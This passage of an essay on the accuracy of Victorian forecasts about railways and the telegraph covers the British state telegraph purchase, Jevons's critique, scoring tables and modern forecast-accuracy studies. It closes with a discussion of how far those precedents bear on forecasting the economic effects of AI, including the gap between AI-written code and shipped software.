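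The first obstacle was the price. According to Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907), written to warn Americans against public ownership, the government offered the companies the money they had invested plus allowances for future profits and for the compulsory sale. The companies refused, citing Gladstone's Act of 1844, under which railways could expect 25 years' profits. The two sides settled on 20 years' profits, although the stock market valued the largest company at no more than about 14 years' dividends.

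The railways also had a claim, because most of the wires ran beside their tracks on leases with an average of 24 years left. Once the leases ended, the railways could demand higher rents or open their own telegraph businesses. Scudamore admitted that he had not known the terms of these leases when the purchase bill had its second reading. The government told Parliament in 1869 that the railways' rights would cost £700,000, but it eventually paid about £2 million.

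Two members of the committee on the bill, George Goschen and George Leeman, had to do the cross-examining themselves, because the government had by then settled with nearly all the bill's opponents. Leeman, who had twenty years' experience of railways, said that Scudamore's latest figure of £6 million would prove as wrong as his earlier £2.4 million. Scudamore assured Goschen that the committee could rely on his estimates.

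| | Scudamore's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | £2.4 million in 1866, £6 million in 1868 | About £8 million |
| Cost of extending the lines | £100,000 in 1868, £300,000 in 1869 | £1.7 million by 1873, without repairs |
| Messages in the first year | 11.65 million | 9.85 million in 1870–71, 19.25 million in 1874–75 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51 to 56 percent | 57 percent at first, over 96 percent in 1874–75 |
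| Profit a year, before interest | £200,000 to £360,000, then rising | £303,456 at first, £36,725 in 1874–75 |

Scudamore's traffic forecast was good. He started from the 7.5 million messages the companies would probably carry in 1869 and estimated how many more messages people would send once a long-distance telegram cost one shilling instead of two. He then added 10 percent for new offices and cheaper delivery. Traffic fell short of his figure in the first year but passed it within a few years.

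His cost forecast began with the £330,000 the companies spent in 1866. He subtracted the cost of their duplicate offices and of business the state would drop, which left £265,000, and added a tenth for new lines. He then allowed only about £87,000 for carrying 55 percent more messages, because the largest company had recently more than doubled its business while its expenses rose by a third. This brought the total to £379,000, compared with £680,000 in revenue from telegrams.

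Scudamore's profit forecast looked right for the first fourteen months. But between 1871 and 1874, running costs rose by 110 percent while the number of messages grew by 81 percent. If costs had followed the pattern of the company he cited, they would have risen by about 25 percent. He had also used savings-bank deposits without authority to pay for some of the new lines, and he left the Post Office in 1875.

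### Jevons makes the case for purchase

William Stanley Jevons, an economist in Manchester, had supported the purchase with better arguments than Scudamore's. In April 1867 he read a paper to the city's Statistical Society, which Jevons, in *Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers*, later reprinted. He argued that no general principle could decide what the state should run. The Post Office was efficient and the naval dockyards were a disgrace, so he asked which of the two a new undertaking would resemble. State management worked best under four conditions:

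1. Only a single system can coordinate the work, which is spread across the country.
2. The work is routine.
3. The public can see mistakes at once.
4. The undertaking needs little capital, so that its yearly accounts show whether it really pays.

Jevons opposed state purchase of the railways because they needed far too much capital and their traffic was too irregular for an official routine. He thought the telegraph met his first three conditions for state management almost as well as the Post Office did, and could meet the fourth, low capital spending, if contractors owned and maintained the wires.

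Jevons also identified the main danger, which was that cutting rates could raise costs faster than receipts. A postman can deliver two letters to a house as easily as one, but two telegrams take a clerk twice as long to send as one. When Belgium cut its rate at the end of 1865, the number of inland messages more than doubled within a year, but receipts from them rose only 18 percent and the telegraphs' total profit fell by 40 percent. A London company that charged fourpence and sixpence had never paid a dividend. Jevons advised against any large price cut at first, but he concluded that the state would incur "no loss", because it could save on offices and delivery, and he urged it to buy the telegraphs immediately.

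### Jevons explains the failure

In December 1875 Jevons published an article comparing the telegraph department's promises with its results. He acknowledged that the service was good. Traffic had grown from about 6 million messages a year to 20 million, and the average price had fallen from 2s 2d to 1s 2d. But he called the purchase a financial "blunder". He calculated that, on Scudamore's reasoning, so much traffic should have earned £600,000 a year.

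The department's defenders said that penny postage had also lost money at first. Rowland Hill's reform of 1840, which let people send a letter anywhere in the country for a penny, had cut the Post Office's profit by more than two-thirds. Jevons compared the five years after each reform (amounts to the nearest thousand pounds):

| Year after the reform | Post Office profit | Telegraph profit |
|---|---|---|
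| First | £501,000 | £303,000 |
| Second | £561,000 | £160,000 |
| Third | £601,000 | £103,000 |
| Fourth | £640,000 | £90,000 |
| Fifth | £720,000 | £37,000 |

Post Office profits began to recover at once, while telegraph profits kept falling. Jevons explained the difference with the argument he had made in 1867. Clerks had to receive each telegram, send it, often resend it, and write it out for a messenger to deliver. The average message had 17 words, but the addresses added 12 and the operators' instructions 14, so the department transmitted 43 words for a shilling. He suggested charging for the addresses so that senders would shorten them.

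His other reasons were that the government had raised the salaries of the companies' former staff, employed proportionately more supervisors than four separate companies had needed, and charged newspapers too little for their telegrams. He concluded that a government department could not run a business as cheaply as a firm facing competition. He added that cheap telegrams encouraged trivial messages, and that he had heard of men telegraphing for a clean pocket handkerchief.

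Jevons was less strict with himself than with Scudamore. He recalled that in 1867 he had put the cost of reorganising and extending the system at £2.5 million, and boasted of being "at least twenty-five times more correct" than the official in charge. He seems to have got this figure by dividing his estimate by Scudamore's £100,000, which doesn't measure how close either was to the result. His estimate was still excellent, since Meyer puts the spending by 1875 at about the same sum. But he left out his own forecast that the purchase price would be not much more than £2.5 million, almost the same as the £2.4 million for which he now criticised Scudamore. He also quoted his paper's warning about costs without mentioning that he had promised there would be no loss.

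He had been right that people would send many more telegrams at a low uniform price, and right about why the extra messages would be expensive. But he wrongly expected savings on offices and delivery to pay for them. He did not excuse his mistake by pointing out that the government had ignored his advice to leave the wires to contractors.

Jevons also made new forecasts in 1875, and these were too gloomy. He thought the telegraphs could never pay their real expenses under the existing tariff. By 1879–80 they were covering the interest on their bonds at the same shilling rate, although Jevons would also have wanted them to save for new wires and repay the debt. He predicted that a sixpenny rate would bring 50 million messages a year and a loss of about £1 million. Parliament cut the minimum charge to sixpence in 1885, against the government's wishes, and traffic reached 79 million messages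 in 1895–96. Meyer's figures imply an average loss of under £500,000 a year from 1892 to 1906, including interest on the bonds.

The recovery of 1879–80 suggests that costs did not always have to rise as fast as traffic. Meyer blames the later losses on Parliament, which cut the price and raised wages under pressure from organised telegraph workers. He was arguing a case, but his evidence on wages is strong. Traffic grew by 16 percent between 1895–96 and 1902–03, which should have made each message cheaper to handle. Instead, the wage cost per message rose from about 5½ pence to more than 6 pence.

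| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison, 1836: railways will become very profitable monopolies | Right about mergers, wrong about profits | Far too high for profits | No date given | Shareholders gain at the public's expense: mostly wrong |
| Morse, 1838: a private company could monopolise the telegraph | Right | Too strong about the harm | No date given | The company: right |
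| Johnson, 1845: the telegraph will not cover its costs | Wrong | Wrong | No date given | Not stated |
| Scudamore, 1868: more telegrams at a shilling | Right | Right, then too low | Slightly late | Senders: right |
| Scudamore, 1868: a growing profit | Wrong | Far too high | Right for the first year only | Taxpayers: wrong |
| Jevons, 1867: greater use and no loss | Right about use, wrong about the loss | Far too low for the purchase price | No date given | The public: right for senders, wrong for taxpayers |
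| Jevons, 1875: a sixpenny rate will increase both traffic and losses | Right | Too low for traffic, too high for losses | No date given | Senders gain, taxpayers lose: right |

### When a warning changes the result

Morrison forecast what railway companies would do if Parliament kept no power over their charges, but in 1844 Parliament took some. That power is not a convincing explanation for the companies' low profits, because it applied only to lines earning 10 percent, and few did. The low profits should therefore count against his forecast. The mergers before 1921 count in its favour, but the merger into four companies that year does not, because Parliament ordered it.

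The American telegraph is a clearer test, because Congress heard the warnings and did almost nothing for decades. A monopoly formed, so Morse's forecast was right. In Britain, the state bought the telegraph companies before they could form a monopoly. Their earlier offer to merge and accept legal limits on their prices and dividends suggests they were moving toward one. The state then gave itself a monopoly, although Scudamore had told Parliament that he would never want one.

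Some warnings had unintended effects. Gladstone's purchase terms, written to protect the public from railway monopolies, helped the telegraph companies demand a higher price. Meyer thinks talk of a state purchase stopped the companies from investing between 1865 and 1868, which left more towns without a telegraph office, the problem Scudamore was complaining about. Odlyzko suspects that critics of the Railway Mania may have encouraged investment. Morrison, for example, kept saying that railways would make too much money, which readers with savings could easily take as a reason to buy shares.

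Jevons hoped the state would take on one more service, a parcel post, but in 1875 he feared that the telegraph's losses had made any new government industry almost impossible for a generation. The Post Office began carrying parcels in 1883, a year after his death, and paid the railways to move them.

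## Which forecasters and which forecasts held up

Like Jevons, most people who made several forecasts were right about some things and badly wrong about others. That makes it hard to divide them into good and bad forecasters, but it helps in comparing kinds of forecast.

Scholars have rarely looked back at a nineteenth-century invention in this way. The closest precedent is *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979), a book on the Atlantic cable of 1866. Technology assessment tries to work out an invention's effects on society before people adopt it, and the book applies this method to an invention more than a century old. The book can go into depth because it studies one cable, but comparing forecasters requires many cases.

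### Scores for 55 forecasts

The tables for the eight groups of cases contain 55 scored forecasts. Of these, 26 were right about the direction of change, 23 were right in part or with some qualification, and six were plainly wrong. The forecasts were much less accurate about size. Of the 40 definite enough to score on size, nine were about right, and at least 20 of the rest overstated the effect. Only 13 forecasts stated or clearly implied a date. Five of those came true on time, one held only for its first year, and in the other seven the change came late.

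The score on direction makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because a forecast usually has only two possible directions and an undated one can't be marked wrong for coming true late. If undated forecasts had been given twenty years to come true, Marx's forecast about famine and Pönitz's about German armies would have counted as wrong.

The scores are also editorial judgements, made with the outcomes already known. The forecasts are few, hand-picked and often loosely worded, and Marx, George and Dalhousie account for three each. Another editor would change some of the scores, so a difference of a few forecasts between two groups means little. But the difference between the scores for direction and those for size is too large to explain that way.

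The table below groups 28 forecasts by subject, including a few about ships, cables and costs that are not in the earlier tables. A dash means the point does not apply or the forecaster did not address it.

| Subject | Forecaster, date and claim | Interest at stake | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Maclaren, 1824: trains at 20 miles an hour | None known | Right | Right for ordinary trains | – | Right |
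| Feasibility | Wood, 1825: trains will not reach 12 to 20 miles an hour | Wanted people to adopt engines | Right that they would get faster | Far too low | – | Partly right |
| Feasibility | Lardner, 1836: no direct steam voyage from Bristol to New York | Lectures and book sales | Wrong | Wrong | – | – |
| Feasibility | Thomson, 1856: three words a minute across the Atlantic | Joined the cable company's board that year | Right | Slightly too high | – | – |
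| Cost | Engineers, 1836: £5.7 million for six railways | Worked for the promoters | – | Half the true cost | – | – |
| Cost | Lardner, 1846: new lines at £30,000 a mile | None known | Right | Nearly right | Right | – |
| Cost | Field, about 1856: an Atlantic cable by 1857 for £350,000 | Promoter | Right that it could work | Far too low | Nine years late | – |
| Demand | Traffic takers, 1836: revenue of six lines | Worked for the promoters | Right | Too high | Late | Partly right |
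| Demand | Whitney, 1845: Asian trade will cross America | Wanted a land grant | Weakly right | Far too high | – | Mostly wrong |
| Demand | Bennett, 1845: "mere newspapers" will die | Owned a newspaper | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Demand | Scudamore, 1868: more telegrams at a shilling | Proposed the state purchase | Right | Right at first | Slightly late | Right |
| Profit | McCulloch, 1846: many railway schemes will ruin their backers | None known | Right | Too mild | – | Right |
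| Profit | Morrison, 1846: profits may reach £28 million in 20 or 30 years | Wanted state control | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Profit | Scudamore, 1868: a growing profit from telegrams | Proposed the state purchase | Wrong | Far too high | First year only | Wrong |
| Direct use | Liverpool and Manchester committee, 1824: goods a third cheaper | Promoters, and customers too | Right | Right | Right | Right |
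| Direct use | Dalhousie, 1853: troops will move in days instead of months | Governed India | Right | Nearly right | – | Right |
| Direct use | Marx, 1853: railways will avert famine | None known | Right | Right in peacetime | – | Right |
| Direct use | *New York Evening Post*, 1866: the cable will level prices | None known | Right | – | – | Right |
| Who gains | Coffin, 1826: the road trades face ruin | None known | Partly right | – | – | Mostly right |
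| Who gains | *The Nation*, 1866: a few great houses will control commerce | None known | Partly right | Too strong | – | Partly right |
| Who gains | George, 1868: landowners will gain | None known | Right | – | Late | Right |
| Morals and politics | Chevalier, 1832: railways will bring peace | Edited a movement's newspaper | Partly right | Wrong | – | Partly right |
| Morals and politics | Morse, 1838: a company could monopolise the telegraph | Hoped to sell his rights to the government | Right | Too strong | – | Right |
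| Morals and politics | Marx, 1853: the end of caste | None known | Weakly right | Far too strong | – | – |
| Morals and politics | Morse, 1856: a universal union | Was seeking support for the cable | Weakly right | Far too strong | – | Wrong |
| Morals and politics | Gannett, 1858: the unity of mankind | None known | Weakly right | Far too strong | – | Mostly wrong |
| Morals and politics | George, 1868: a railway company will dominate politics | None known | Right | – | Right | Right |
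| Morals and politics | Thomson, 1887: Ireland will not need a parliament | Opposed Home Rule | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |

### The same person on two questions

Comparing one person's forecasts is fairer than comparing different people's, because the forecaster's knowledge and temperament stay roughly the same. Marx was right that trains would carry grain to hungry districts but wrong that they would dissolve caste. Morse foresaw the telegraph monopoly but not that wars would continue. Thomson's forecasts about cable signals were much more accurate than his forecasts about Irish nationalists.

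In each pair, the better forecast depended on people continuing to want what they already wanted. Merchants would send grain where prices were high, and a telegraph company would try to get rid of its rivals. The worse forecast depended on people changing or wanting less. Political forecasts could also hold up, as George's warning about the Central Pacific did. He assumed only that a company with that much money at stake would try to influence the legislature.

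Assuming unchanged motives did not guarantee success, as Morrison's mistaken forecast of monopoly profits in 1836 shows.

Profit was hard to forecast because it is the difference between revenue and costs, so modest errors in both could produce a large error in profit. Scudamore expected £680,000 in revenue from telegrams and £379,000 in costs, which leaves a profit of £301,000. If revenue comes in a fifth lower and costs a fifth higher, the profit is only £89,000, a fall of 70 percent. A railway promoter who promised a percentage return also had to divide the profit by an estimate of construction costs, which could be wrong too. Someone who forecast only the number of telegrams avoided most of these sources of error.

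### Promoters, sceptics and outsiders

Many promoters exaggerated demand, especially during the Railway Mania, but not all did. The builders of the Liverpool and Manchester line underestimated how many passengers it would carry, and Scudamore's forecast of the number of telegrams was good. Even the traffic takers' revenue forecasts of 1836 were within about 20 percent of actual revenue by 1843.

Promoters underestimated costs much more consistently. The railways of the 1830s cost twice the estimate, those of the 1840s about one and a half times the estimate, and the Atlantic cable more than five times what Field had raised. Engerman (2005), in *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts*, says that the promoters of public works often set their first estimates low to make the projects politically acceptable. The better estimates came from people who were not trying to get a project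 approved, such as Lardner in 1846, Brunel on the cable and Major Kennedy on the Indian lines. Two of these three were engineers, but engineers had also produced the railway companies' low estimates, so training mattered less than who was paying.

Self-interest explains less about the forecasts of peace, since Gannett had nothing to gain from the cable and was as wrong as Morse. The Liverpool merchants who promised cheaper carriage were right on all four points, although they had a great deal to gain.

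Sceptics were mostly right when they doubted that investors would get their money back, as McCulloch did, but mostly wrong when they doubted what the machines could do, as Wood and the *Quarterly* reviewer did. Two exceptions were Thomson, whose technical doubts about long cables rested on a sound theory, and Cave Johnson, whose doubts about telegraph revenue were wrong.

Figures helped critics only when they measured something that would stay the same over the forecast period. Lardner's £27 million figure for the railways of 1846 was persuasive because the public could not quickly start spending four times as much on travel. His coal calculation for steamships was unreliable because it measured engines that were improving every year. McCulloch and *The Era* were right about the Mania without figures, but could not say how bad it would be. Promoters of the Atlantic cable relied too heavily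 on earlier successes. According to PBS, the success of the first undersea lines, which were short and shallow, made the Atlantic cable look like a safer investment than it was.

Outsiders did surprisingly well. Maclaren, a newspaper editor who reasoned from the physics of friction, forecast train speeds better than Wood, who had worked with locomotives for years and reasoned from the engines he knew. Morrison, a cloth merchant, and Pearson, a solicitor, were also outsiders. Cyrus Field had made his money in paper, and American Heritage suggests that he would never have attempted the Atlantic cable if he had known more about telegraphy. The cable took him 12 years, much longer than he had expected but less than the decades others had predicted. This evidence is too weak to rank outsiders above experts, because outsiders whose projects failed are mostly forgotten.

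Editors and theorists were more accurate on some subjects than others. The *Evening Post* was right about cotton prices, but *The Times* was wrong about peace. The early steps of Pecqueur's and Marx's arguments held up well, but the later ones held up poorly.

Short-range forecasts were not reliably more accurate. Morrison's forecast for the 1870s came true, while the traffic takers of 1845 were badly wrong about 1850. Engerman quotes an even shorter-range forecast from January 1861, when the Richmond slave dealers Betts and Gregory told their customers that the market was active, "with an upward tendency". The Civil War began three months later. Like the railway investors of 1845, the dealers were close to the market and had money in it.

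### Five ways to be wrong

Engerman, an economic historian, gives five reasons why forecasts fail. The railway and telegraph cases, which are not his, include an example of each:

1. The forecaster's model is wrong or leaves something out. Lardner assumed that the amount of traffic was fixed, so he expected trains to replace horses.
2. A shock intervenes. Whitney's route from Asia lost much of its appeal when the Suez Canal opened.
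3. The data are wrong, or the forecaster misreads them. Whitehouse took three separate wires for one thick one.
4. The forecast is part of a policy debate. Thomson wanted to keep Ireland in the United Kingdom and found a technical reason why it should stay.
5. The forecaster says where things will end up but not how long they will take.

Engerman thinks the last problem deserves more attention, and the cases support him, since 42 of the 55 forecasts had no date. His own examples show that giving a date is not enough. In 1858 Lincoln thought slavery could not end peacefully in less than a hundred years, but it ended through war seven years later. In 1808 Thomas Jefferson called the plan for the Erie Canal "little short of madness" and a century ahead of its time. He still thought so in 1822, three years before the canal opened.

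In these two cases change came sooner than forecast, whereas in seven of the 55 forecasts it came later. The difference may just reflect who chose to give a date. Railway enthusiasts wanted to promise something within an investor's lifetime, while Lincoln was trying to reassure voters that nothing sudden would happen.

In 1865, two years before he recommended buying the telegraphs, Jevons forecast that dwindling coal would check Britain's progress within a century. Engerman finds that he was nearly right about when Britain fell behind other countries, but wrong about why. Charles Babbage, the designer of calculating engines, had made a better argument thirty years earlier. He too expected coal to run out, but thought its rising price would make people invent other sources of heat long before then. Lardner's calculation about horses and the forecasts of Bennett and *The Nation* left out this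 kind of adjustment.

### Effects that few people forecast

The scores cover only the effects that forecasters mentioned, so they leave out some of the largest errors, such as failing to mention standard time. Noon by the sun comes about ten minutes later in Bristol than in London, which hardly mattered to coach passengers but made railway timetables confusing. The Great Western Railway put its stations on London time in 1840. Parliament made Greenwich time the legal time of Great Britain in 1880, and American railways adopted time zones in 1883.

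Some people foresaw uniform national time. Historians credit the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, who died in 1828, with suggesting a single time for the whole country, though he did not derive the idea from railways. In 1847 Henry Booth, whose passenger figures had encouraged the traffic takers, published a pamphlet calling for uniform time. Several railways were already using it.

Joseph Henry, the first head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, foresaw storm warnings earlier and more clearly. In 1847, before any such service existed, he proposed using the telegraph to warn observers in the north and east of approaching storms. After a storm wrecked British and French ships in the Black Sea in November 1854, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that telegraph messages could have tracked it across Europe. *The Times* printed its first daily weather forecasts in 1861.

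In 1842 William Cooke, who shared the first British telegraph patent, published a plan for using the telegraph to run trains safely in both directions on a single track. American railway managers still regarded the wires as a nuisance nine years later.

It is harder to credit anyone with forecasting the rise of large salaried management. Pecqueur expected bigger firms and *The Nation* expected merchants to become clerks, but neither described layers of managers who owned little of the business they ran. Daniel McCallum, who ran operations on the New York and Erie Railroad, explained the need for such managers in the mid-1850s, but he was describing a problem he already had. He wrote that one superintendent could look after fifty miles of line in person but not five hundred.

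Wordsworth foresaw crowds of trippers at Windermere, but hardly anyone seems to have forecast mass tourism as an industry. None of the 55 forecasts mentions the telegraph's effect on science. According to *Telegraph*, the electricians who worked on the telegraph helped establish electrical engineering as a discipline, and the difficulties of undersea cables led to major advances in physics and oceanography.

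Booth, Henry and Cooke worked with railways, electricity or telegraphs, and each was trying to solve a particular problem, not describe the society of the future. People who did try to describe it in 1893 left out a great deal. Before the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, a press syndicate asked 74 Americans what life would be like in the 1990s. American Heritage's *Predicting the Present* (2025) finds that they did best on technical and economic questions. John Wanamaker, the postmaster general, expected everyone to have access to a telephone. But nobody mentioned the private petrol-driven car, and almost nobody expected flight or broadcasting. Senator William Peffer of Kansas correctly forecast air travel, but in the same essay he wrongly forecast the abolition of war.

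### Hit rates in modern research

Modern researchers have checked larger numbers of forecasts under fixed rules. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only method and time horizon reliably affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert judgment was best for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Unlike the Victorians, these forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late.

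These results came from about 310 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Carie Mullins, one of the researchers, extended the project in 2012 by extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checking 1,055 of them. Numerical trends again did best.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so one made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 35 percent succeeded. The rate was 48 percent for forecasts from numerical trends and 16 percent for those from expert opinion. By subject, forecasts about the economy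 did worst, at 18 percent.

The ranking of methods is less reliable than it looks, because it may reflect the few reports behind it more than the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report. That report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The forecasts from numerical trends came from three reports, whose success rates ranged from 20 to 68 percent. Without the best of the three, a NASA study, the rate for numerical trends falls to about 37 percent, slightly below the 38 percent for models.

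Mullins also found almost no difference in accuracy between forecasts with horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20. But her rule allows more error on distant forecasts, from three years on a ten-year forecast to nine on a thirty-year one. The 1846 forecast in *The Times* that railway capital would reach £1,000 million in 30 years would still have failed, because reaching that sum took more than 40. Cyrus Field's promise of a cable in about a year would have been allowed only about four months of error.

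Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, skipping any they felt unable to judge. The score depended on whether the technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

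The same contrast appears in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), which reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967. Fewer than half arrived as predicted by 2000, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication did. Kott and Perconti report that Albright attributed this success to the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost already under way in 1967. Victorian forecasters had no such advantage with the telegraph. Seven of the 18 telegraph forecasts were plainly right on direction, compared with 19 of the 37 railway forecasts, probably because so many of the telegraph forecasts were of peace or unity.

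| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 310, on technology | On time, within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects, 10 years or more ahead | The same | 35% |
| Albright | 100, on technology, 33 years ahead | Good and on time, in reviewers' judgement | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | The technology exists, with partial credit | 76% |

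Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by whether a system existed, regardless of whether any army had adopted it or what it had changed. By that standard, Chevalier's Mediterranean plan would score nearly perfectly, since companies built many of the railways and steamship lines he described. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, which they consider just as serious a failure. But scoring rules cannot explain why long-range forecasts succeeded 14 percent of the time in one study and 35 percent in another that used the same 30 percent allowance. The choice of documents probably explains that difference, since Mullins's client had picked her documents partly for their analytical rigour.

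Verdicts on individual futurists differ even more. Holden Karnofsky, of the blog Cold Takes, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the predictions of three science fiction writers. About half of Isaac Asimov's predictions were right, and about 35 percent of Robert Heinlein's. Karnofsky considered this record fine. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed a different group and thought their record poor, rating the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 percent accurate. He also disputes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim to 86 percent accuracy, which includes 12 predictions that were off by a year or two.

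Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such totals, partly because they rarely include a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, so easy forecasts count as much as hard ones. He had commissioned Mullins's study for a grant-making foundation, but in his notes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He objects that the study treats every forecast as a forecast of a date. Suppose someone predicts that 52 percent of women will have jobs in ten years, and the true figure turns out to be 51 percent and rising by a tenth of a point a year. The forecast is nearly perfect, but it counts as a failure because the figure reaches 52 percent ten years late.

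The same notes include better evidence on how accuracy changes with time horizon, from a tournament in which many people answered identical questions. About a year before the answers were known, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance on one measure. The best forecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Few of the questions concerned events more than a year away.

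Muehlhauser also complains that long-range forecasters seldom say how confident they are. None of the 55 Victorian forecasts included a probability. The directors of the London and Southampton Railway (later the London and South Western) came closest in 1837, when they predicted the line's revenue with "absolute certainty", but it had still not earned that amount nine years later.

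## What the record implies for forecasting the effects of AI

Today's AI forecasters give dates and probabilities more often than the Victorians did, so their mistakes are easier to find. But the Victorian record is useful for forecasting AI's effects only if AI resembles railways or telegraphs in the ways that matter. American historians once tried a similar comparison for spaceflight.

### Railways and spaceflight

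In the early 1960s NASA sponsored a study that used the railroad to forecast the effects of the space programme. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the resulting book, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). The contributors, who included Robert Fogel and Alfred Chandler, were each supposed to work out how the railroad had affected one area of life and then draw "an analogy with the possible space impact today". Launius (2013), in *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited*, calls the result disappointing.

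One reason may be that the book's conclusions were too general. Mazlish concluded from the essays, for example, that no single invention determines how an economy develops, and that each one helps some places and harms others. These rules fit almost any invention, so NASA could not use them to learn what spaceflight in particular would do. Railways also had a ready market, since they took over goods and passengers that people were already paying to move, while in 1965 hardly anyone was paying to send anything into space.

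Launius found the comparison more useful for the narrower question of how governments can encourage private investment. American governments helped railroads with land grants, tax breaks, subsidies, monopolies and looser rules on labour and safety. Some of these measures failed and others did unintended harm. The railway record may likewise help AI forecasters more in choosing questions than in answering them.

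### How AI resembles the networks

Many people have compared the railway and AI booms. In *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, the columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2025) finds the parallels "extraordinary". Private investors are again spending enormous sums before they know what the returns will be. AI is also lowering the price of basic inputs (text, computer code and some kinds of analysis), as railways did for transport and telegraphs did for news.

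People may also be slow to find the best uses of AI, as railway managers were with the telegraph. Rinehart (2026) told the United States Senate that manufacturers gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories, which had been arranged around one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes heavy investment before any measurable gain in productivity as characteristic of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. That is true, but an investment bubble looks the same in its early years, so the pattern is weak evidence that the gains will come.

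AI also differs from railways and telegraphs in ways that could matter more. An AI system can do some of the work that people used to do, whereas a train carried wheat to market but did not grow it or decide where to sell it. AI companies also use their models to help develop the next ones, while locomotives did not help design their successors. And AI has spread much faster, partly because companies could reach their customers through existing phones and cables. Most Victorians never sent a telegram across the Atlantic, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT.

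### Normal technology or a break with the past?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to use those products and slowly reorganising work around them. Faster research does little to speed up the later stages, which depend on training, law and habit. They consider exam results weak evidence of usefulness, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering bar exam questions. People also have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of the paper's examples is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases.

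Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the opposite case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, its output less than doubles, because there are too few people to run the machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can build more labour just as they build more machines, and output can double. Some of the extra output pays for more AI, and some of the AI does research that raises output further. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, though they caution against high confidence in this. AI with such effects would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

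People who expect AI to break with the past have a good reply to arguments from precedent. Electricity and television did not automate most thinking, but nobody could have explained how they would. With AI the mechanism is obvious, so the earlier cases are weak evidence about whether it will happen, though they are better evidence about how quickly organisations adopt a machine once it exists.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether some steps in most kinds of work will still need people. Software is the best place to look for evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and record almost everything they do.

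### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone:

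| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The number of new apps rose across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps did not. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

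Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage of writing and one of review, equally important and both starting at 1, the formula is

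output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and people review no more than before, output rises by 21 percent. If AI writes ten times as much code, output rises by 26 percent, and further increases in code add almost nothing. But if AI doubles both code and review, output doubles. The formula therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor only until AI can do the reviewing, after which it supports their opponents.

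The study covers public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, and some of the code they wrote may appear in later releases. Even so, an investor who judged AI by lines of code would repeat the mistake of the railway shareholders who confused passenger numbers with revenue.

Workers' own impressions of AI's effects can also mislead forecasters. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower (Quartz, 2026). METR later found signs that newer tools saved time, but considered the evidence unreliable.

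### Capability, adoption, profit and social effect

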